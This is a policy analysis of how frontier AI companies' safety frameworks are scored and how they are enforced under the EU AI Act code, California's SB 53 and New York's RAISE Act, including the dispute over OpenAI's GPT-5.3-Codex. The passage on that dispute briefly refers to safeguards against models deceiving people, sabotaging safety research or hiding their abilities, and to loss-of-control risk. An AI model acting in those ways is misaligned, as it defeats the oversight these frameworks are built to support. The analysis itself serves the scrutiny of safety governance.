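In a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies that six companies published at the government's request with all 42 groups of practices on the list. Fifteen people helped score the policies, giving 2 points if a policy met a practice, 1 if it might, and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84.

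| Company | Score | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Security of model weights, and misuse |

Anthropic was the only company that had published a scaling policy, yet three others scored within 8 percentage points of Anthropic because all 42 practices counted equally and only seven concerned responsible scaling. A company that scored zero on those seven could still have reached 83%, more than Anthropic's total. The scores for each category are more informative for readers who care mainly about catastrophic risks.

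All six companies met the practice on the government's list of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suggested that the government had worded it too broadly. No company met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

MIRI judged the policies more harshly and considered none of them close to adequate, though it thought some were much better than others. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can satisfy most of a modest list and still be unprepared for a catastrophe.

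### Anthropic's first policy, practice by practice

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at a single company. *Responsible Scaling*, their study for the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy with the government's more detailed advice on responsible scaling. They counted 27 detailed practices. Four researchers each chose six they considered essential to a scaling policy. The study kept the eight that at least two of them had chosen, then combined two on thresholds, leaving seven.

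| Practice | What Anthropic did well | What the study found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous risk assessment | Combined tests of current abilities with forecasts of future ones | Tests can understate what a model can do |
| Monitoring during and after development | Tested every three months and after each fourfold increase in computing power | After release, relied on automated detection |
| Clear risk thresholds | Linked levels of danger to stronger protections | Vague, partly relative, and not divided by type of risk |
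| Safeguards before proceeding | Set goals for reducing risk, not just procedures to follow | Too little detail, especially on misuse |
| Informing governments | Mentioned consultation in an extreme emergency | No reporting in other cases |
| Preparing to pause | Committed to plan for a pause | Coordination with other companies and customers |
| Outside verification | Planned external audits at level 4 | Should begin at level 3 |

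The study gave no numerical scores, so the useful part is the reasoning behind each judgement. On risk assessment, for example, the researchers cited an experiment in which a model gave better answers after someone offered it a $300,000 tip. If such a small change in wording can raise a score, a failed test tells a company only that the model failed under those conditions.

The researchers praised Anthropic's commitment on pausing and wanted other companies to copy it. But they noted that if a company paused, its customers might switch to a less careful one. They suggested that companies write the possibility of an emergency pause into customer contracts, so that keeping the promise would be less disruptive.

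They argued that level 4 was too late for the first audits because level 3 already involved a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. They compared this with aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and governments inspect manufacturers. Failures in that chain preceded the loss of a panel from an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. The example supports outside checks but also shows that several layers of inspection can fail together.

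### How much risk do other industries accept?

The study's main criticism was that Anthropic's thresholds were too high and too vague to verify. To show this, the researchers borrowed the idea of "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people. Other industries often limit how frequently such events may happen.

The limits for events with 1,000 or more deaths come from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe starts at the same death toll. The loosest limit was 1 in 10,000 a year, and the strictest was 1 in 10 billion a year.

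For comparison, the researchers used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's (2017) estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster on this scale is more than 1 in 100 a year. Anthropic had tentatively written that a model would reach level 4 for misuse if AI became "the primary source" of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. AI would then have to add at least as much risk as all other sources combined, so if those sources add 1 in 100 a year, Anthropic's threshold is also at least 1 in 100 a year.

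The gap is then simple to calculate: 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100.

| Limit on events with 1,000 or more deaths | Maximum frequency | A threshold of 1 in 100 a year is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive, 1991 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 times |
| The same regulator, after a later revision | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1,000 times |
| Czech Republic, hazardous facilities | 1 in 10 billion a year | 100 million times |

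A 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year means a 63% chance of at least one disaster over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over a century is about 1%.

The researchers tentatively suggested setting the level 4 threshold somewhere between the loosest and the strictest limits, and the level 3 threshold a hundred times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for level 4 would use 1 in a million for level 3. They also wanted lower limits for larger disasters. If the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths becomes 1 in 10 million for a million deaths.

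They also objected to defining danger relative to other risks, which creates two problems that an absolute limit avoids. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before Anthropic's level 4 applied, even though the world would already be more dangerous. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the baseline suited it.

### Does the hundredfold gap hold up?

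The comparison is indirect because industrial limits normally apply to the risk that remains with safeguards working, whereas the proposed AI thresholds apply to a model's risk before safeguards. Anthropic would have had to add safeguards if a model reached level 4. If those safeguards had stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks, a risk of 1 in 100 would have fallen to 1 in 100,000, which is within the loosest industrial limit.

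But a model just below level 4 would have had only level 3 safeguards. These would have had to remove about 99% of the risk to meet even the loosest limit, and Anthropic's policy gave no figure for how effective they had to be. The calculation therefore shows how much the company would have been relying on those safeguards, but it does not prove that Anthropic was willing to accept a disaster every century.

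A bigger difficulty is that AI's accident record is too short to check such small probabilities. It would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 years. A fleet of 3,000 similar ships can provide that much experience in a decade, but AI companies have no comparable record.

The researchers recognised this and recommended using written thresholds as well. They also thought a government agency or an industry body should eventually set common standards, instead of each company choosing its own. A number would be useful even if the estimates were rough, because a company would have to state how much risk it accepts and others could see whether that amount grows.

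### What Anthropic later adopted

By version 2.2, Anthropic's policy had moved towards several of the study's recommendations.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alert governments at a set threshold | Adopted for models that need more than level 2 protection |
| Set thresholds for separate types of risk | Partly adopted, with separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research |
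| Have outsiders check test methods and results by level 3 | Partly adopted, with roughly yearly outside reviews of procedure but not of outcomes |
| Set numerical limits on absolute risk | Not adopted |

The study may not have caused these changes, since the UK government had suggested similar practices months earlier. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to analyse absolute risk, as the researchers wanted, but still sets no numerical limit. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge on pausing that the researchers had wanted its rivals to copy.

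### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. They assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four areas:

- **Identification:** how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
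- **Analysis:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurements show whether it is within that limit.
- **Treatment:** which safeguards it uses, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits the process.

For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 judgements, so a company can dispute a particular score.

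| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
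| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The four areas count equally. Anthropic's total is therefore (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best practice of its peers on every criterion. In governance, for example, it would copy G42's risk committee (90%), OpenAI's safety advisory group (90%), Anthropic's dedicated risk officer (75%) and Microsoft's internal audit (50%). Taking the best score on every criterion gives 75% for governance and an average of (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4, or about 54%, across the four areas.

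That is three times the median, which suggests that most companies could write much stronger frameworks without inventing anything. It's harder to know whether they could carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five the researchers considered leaders in AI capability. Such a company may find it easy to make ambitious promises about dangerous models because it doesn't have any. The method also takes the highest of twelve partly subjective scores, so it tends to include scores that the assessors mistakenly set too high.

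The imaginary company beats the median by 55 percentage points in governance, but by only 22 in analysis. Low scores are harder to excuse in governance than in analysis. An AI company could now copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had, but methods for calculating the risk from a new model may not exist yet.

### Where the frameworks scored worst

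No company scored 25% or more on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. SaferAI's model answer combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company gave both. xAI aimed to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not say how small the chance had to be. Google DeepMind declined to set any criteria for acceptable risk for its misaligned AI thresholds, which it called exploratory.

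The companies were equally vague about safeguards against misuse. No framework set a measurable standard for how well these must work, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. When OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, readers had no published pass mark to compare that figure with.

The companies scored even worse on unknown risks. Nine scored zero on committing to look for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI had done better in its 2023 framework, which included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. A company that tests only for weapons, hacking and automated research may miss other dangers, even if its tests are thorough.

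Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. More companies promised some form of outside review, and G42 went furthest by committing to annual external audits of its compliance. But no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so a developer could commission a review and keep a critical report private.

### Promises that became weaker

Stelling and colleagues also compared old and new versions of the two frameworks that changed during their study.

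| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would have outsiders test its safeguards | May give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research sped up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research sped up substantially compared with historical rates |
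| Google DeepMind | Named three councils that could review its plans | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

A company can weaken the wording of its framework without becoming less careful. Google may have kept the same councils and simply stopped naming them, and it may have had good reason to drop the twofold figure, which is hard to measure. But neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or made their commitments easier to meet. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed a more important promise, but the company published a long explanation that critics could answer.

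The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

### A reading against the EU code

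The Future of Life Institute also compared frameworks with the EU code for the winter 2025 edition of its index, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced on 2 December. According to the Institute's summary of Measure 4.1 of the code, signatories are to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, justify those thresholds, and leave safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail.

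The Institute found frameworks at five of the eight companies it examined, and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Most of the thresholds it found were descriptions in words:

- Anthropic had separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research but admitted it was uncertain how to choose them. It kept a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations.
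- OpenAI described its High and Critical levels but did not explain how it had arrived at them.
- Google DeepMind attributed its levels to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details.
- Meta had three levels, each with a clear consequence: release the model, do not release it, or stop developing it.

xAI came closest to "measurable". Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. But the Institute found that xAI had not linked these limits to any particular threat or safeguard. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass, and xAI did not explain why that would be safe. Being measurable is only one of the things that Measure 4.1 asks for.

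The comparison describes each framework but includes no verdict on whether it complies. This is sensible, because a company may give regulators details that it does not publish.

### How far can readers trust the scores?

SaferAI's rankings depend partly on its decision to weight the four areas equally. If only risk identification and risk analysis counted, each for half, OpenAI would come first with 30%. Meta would come second with 25%, ahead of Anthropic with 23.5%, and G42 would fall from third place to sixth. But no weighting could give any company more than 49% overall, because none scored above 49% in any area.

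The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement. Choosing "moderately addressed" over "partially addressed" raises the score on a criterion by 25 percentage points. Random disagreements should largely cancel out over 65 criteria, but a generally strict assessor would lower every score. A one-point gap, such as Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, therefore means little. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

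SaferAI was also not neutral in every case. It disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the researchers had also helped write the paper that supplied the criteria. These ties make the published reasons for the scores more important, though they don't make the scores wrong.

A company can also score well for having a practice even if the practice is weak. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, although the company's leadership can decide without it. SaferAI accounted for this under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management, where OpenAI scored 50%. The Future of Life Institute treated the leadership's power to override the group as a central problem in 2026 and recommended that OpenAI remove it.

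The standards may be a poor fit for AI. Older industries developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents, and SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspiration rather than something companies could fully meet today. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. But some dangers from AI could be irreversible, which is a reason to want careful methods before the first accident. The criteria are more convincing when they involve ordinary management, such as having an auditor, than when they call for probabilities that nobody can yet calculate.

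The same company can score much better under a different standard. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot trace a grade to particular clauses as they can with SaferAI's scores. The grades also reflect more than the quality of the documents, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D− without publishing a framework, largely because of the rules they face in China.

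Many of the scores are also out of date. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy assessed Anthropic's first policy, and SaferAI assessed version 2.2, but Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Google has since moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and OpenAI has been rewriting its framework. If SaferAI tested Anthropic's current policy, it would probably score the commitment to halt development below the 50% it gave before. But the new Risk Reports could raise Anthropic's scores for risk analysis and reporting, so the total might rise or fall.

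## Which laws now require a framework, and what happens if a company breaks its own?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU expects a framework from every company that develops the most advanced models and signs its code of practice. New York will start requiring one on 1 January 2027. A company that breaks its own framework in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Fines in the EU can be far larger, but the European Commission has been able to impose them only since 2 August 2026.

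### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

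The safety and security chapter of the EU code describes one way to carry out these duties. It contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out in short form. A developer that follows them takes these steps:

1. Write a safety framework and notify the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.
2. Identify the systemic risks from a model, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
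3. Analyse each risk, using tests of the model and other evidence.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
5. If they are not, add safeguards or security and assess the risks again.
6. Send the AI Office a Model Report before placing the model on the EU market.
7. Keep monitoring the model after release, and report serious incidents.

The developer must complete the full assessment at least once before release. Earlier in development, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain date or amount of training compute.

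The framework must include some things that most companies had not published before. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. It must also describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

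Measure 4.1 of the code, on whether risks are acceptable, comes closest to setting a threshold. For each risk, the developer normally defines a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer always has a plan for the next stage. METR's (2025) example framework, which is based on the code, also describes the safeguards required at each tier.

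The developer then adds a safety margin, which must allow for errors in the assessment and for later improvements to the model. A model that has not reached a tier could therefore still be too close to it to be released.

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU code, signatories base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). These decisions cover development and use as well as release. A company that judges a risk unacceptable therefore cannot publish its test results and carry on, as it could under the G7 code. The EU leaves each company to set its own limit on acceptable risk, as the Seoul commitments do, but the company must now justify that limit to a regulator.

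The public may see much less than the regulator, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". This makes it easier for a company to give the AI Office details that would help attackers or competitors if published. A public document may be vague even when the full version is detailed.

The security commitment contains an exemption that resembles OpenAI's rival clause. A signatory does not have to protect a model under this commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since guarding the weaker model's weights would achieve little. But if one developer openly releases a dangerous model, no other signatory has to secure models weaker than that one under the commitment.

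CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". That judgement fits the low scores company frameworks received against risk-management standards.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

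Most of the smaller signatories are unlikely to have a model that the safety chapter covers. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

Meta said the code restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Like any company that hasn't signed the code, Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

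Signing the code mainly changes how the European Commission checks a company. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, which gives them less paperwork and more certainty. But following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for advanced models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* notes that models already on the market in August 2025 have an extra year, so the Commission cannot enforce the rules against them until August 2027.

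Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code itself. Signatories to the code do, however, promise to carry out the measures they describe in their own frameworks. If a signatory released a model that, under its framework, it should have held back, the Commission would have good reason to ask whether the company had also failed in its legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

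The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines under these powers by late November 2026. Outsiders can infer little from this about how strict it will be, because it had held the powers for less than four months and might begin with private requests for information. Its staffing could matter as much as its legal powers. The experts who led the drafting recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people and recruit technical specialists at well above normal government pay.

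### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He then convened academics and industry experts to suggest a policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Their work shaped SB 53, a less strict bill that he signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties fall on companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). These companies must write, implement and publish a framework for "catastrophic risks", which include the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

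The framework has to cover how the company tests for these risks, reduces them, protects its models and oversees its own staff. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

SB 53 also contains several duties that do not depend on what a company puts in its framework:

- Developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve this purpose.
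- They report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.
- Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

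Legislators weakened several of these rules shortly before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and allowed companies to defend false statements that they made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An intrusion like the Hugging Face breach might therefore fall outside some of these categories if nobody was injured, even though it revealed a serious weakness in OpenAI's controls.

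The argument for this lighter approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that early rules may lock in ineffective methods, while late ones leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better laws. Companies choose and publish their own methods, and the state checks their claims. One of the writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

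Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which should make whistleblowing more likely, but legislators removed contractors from that protection.

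### New York and Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around laws that require companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. It cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the measures in California, New York and Illinois.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but has shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules.

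| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with a framework for those that sign the code | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it |
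| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Internal deployment | Code covers decisions on development and use, but the full assessment is due before release | Framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential risk summaries | Framework must cover it |
| Regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
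| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits address the main criticism of California's law, because a company would have to show an outsider that it had followed its framework even if no one had found a breach. Congress could weaken all three state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them.

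### Why a binding promise can become a vaguer one

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework can face a lawsuit from the state of California, in addition to the embarrassment it already risked. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* described this as giving "legal teeth" to voluntary commitments.

But the company still writes the commitments it can be penalized for breaking, so it has a reason to promise less. Suppose two companies intend to test their released models every three months. One promises this in its framework, while the other writes that it "may conduct periodic tests". Both test after four months. The first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty, but the second has not broken its own. A lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second one's wording. The first company would be no less careful as a result,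 but the public could no longer tell when its tests were late.

The incentive to write a vague framework is weaker in the EU, where frameworks have to meet standards that the company did not write. A signatory that replaced its measurable tiers with a promise to "consider risks as appropriate" could not break that promise, but it would fail to meet the code. California's law lists the subjects a framework must address but sets fewer requirements for how firm or detailed it must be. Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail among the choices California has to make early in implementing the law. If the state accepts vague frameworks from the first companies, others will have little reason to write more specific ones.

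California's low penalty also weakens the incentive. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Such a small fine gives the company little reason to keep a costly promise, but also little reason to remove one that its customers and staff value. The company might worry more about publicity, or about investors, who could sue if it had told them it complied with the law.

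A higher penalty alone would therefore not be enough. It would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also to write promises they could hardly break, so a state would have to set a minimum for what the promises contain.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. In a later reply, which thezvi reproduced, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had argued for a stronger version of the bill.

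On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic explained that the new document was meant to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Keeping the two separate is sensible because a company can try ambitious safeguards more freely if a failed experiment does not break the law.

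Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold, as well as CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sorts models' abilities into tiers. On cyberattacks, SB 53 seems to have led Anthropic to accept a legal duty that goes further than its voluntary policy.

The main dispute is over companies' internal use of their models. Nathan Calvin says Anthropic's compliance framework, which California can enforce, has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic could miss the Responsible Scaling Policy's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model without breaching the compliance framework.

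Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contained a pledge to pause when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the company dropped the pledge on 24 February. If Anthropic had chosen that policy as its legal framework, California could have enforced the pledge between those dates. Anthropic had chosen a separate document, so the duty to comply applied to that document instead.

SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge, because the law lets a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons. When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it praised the law, accurately, for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Anthropic dropped its pledge openly, with a long explanation, and would probably have satisfied SB 53 had the law applied.

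The law also limits what a company can say about a voluntary policy. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their management. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have run a test under its voluntary policy, it could be breaking the law. But it could decide not to run the test and say so.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

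The first public dispute under SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, and therefore state law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026.

The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI listed safeguards against misuse, including refusal training, automated monitoring and a programme that gives trusted users access to advanced capabilities. The Midas Project's complaint concerned separate safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put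 them in place before deployment.

OpenAI rejected this reading, arguing that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

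The claim of ambiguity has some independent support. The forum post that set out version 2's rules concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, and only for large-scale internal deployment. But Calvin read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

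OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, so it acted as if the model did. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded from substitute tests that the model lacked it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's tests may have been clear enough to justify treating the two capabilities differently. Even so, a company can easily avoid a safeguard that depends on a capability nobody can measure well.

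A court would have to decide whether OpenAI clarified its framework or changed it. If the framework always required both abilities, OpenAI complied. If OpenAI narrowed the rule in the system card, it changed its framework on the day it needed the change, and would have had to publish a revised version with its reasons. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework, which is not a contract, the same way.

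The good-faith defence covers false or misleading statements, so it could protect OpenAI's claim to have complied if that claim was reasonable. It does not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework.

A representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the department was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of November, there appears to have been no official finding for or against OpenAI.

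Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies can choose their own plan and change it, as long as they follow it and are honest about it. The dispute shows that even this is hard to enforce, because the state would first have to prove what a company's promise meant, and the company wrote the promise without expecting a court to read it.

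### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began. The company gave a reason similar to Anthropic's for keeping legal compliance separate from its main framework. It did not link the change to the Midas Project's complaint.

OpenAI designated the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code. The table compares the new document with version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

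| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Included, but with no defined tiers |
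| Loss of control | Levels for self-improvement, with related dangers under research | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls mostly exploratory |
| Safeguards at each level | Differ by category | "Appropriate" measures, with no list for each tier |
| Internal use | Safeguards during development for Critical models, and some for High models | Covered "in some cases" |

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. A disaster that killed 100 people would be too small for the Preparedness Framework but well above the legal document's threshold of 50 deaths. OpenAI also had to address manipulation again, a year after it removed persuasion from its main framework. For now, it plans to deal with that risk mostly by monitoring how people use its models, instead of testing the models before release.

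OpenAI also treats a single round of tests as showing the least a model can do. One safety margin it cites is treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, though it does not define "acceptable" with a number.

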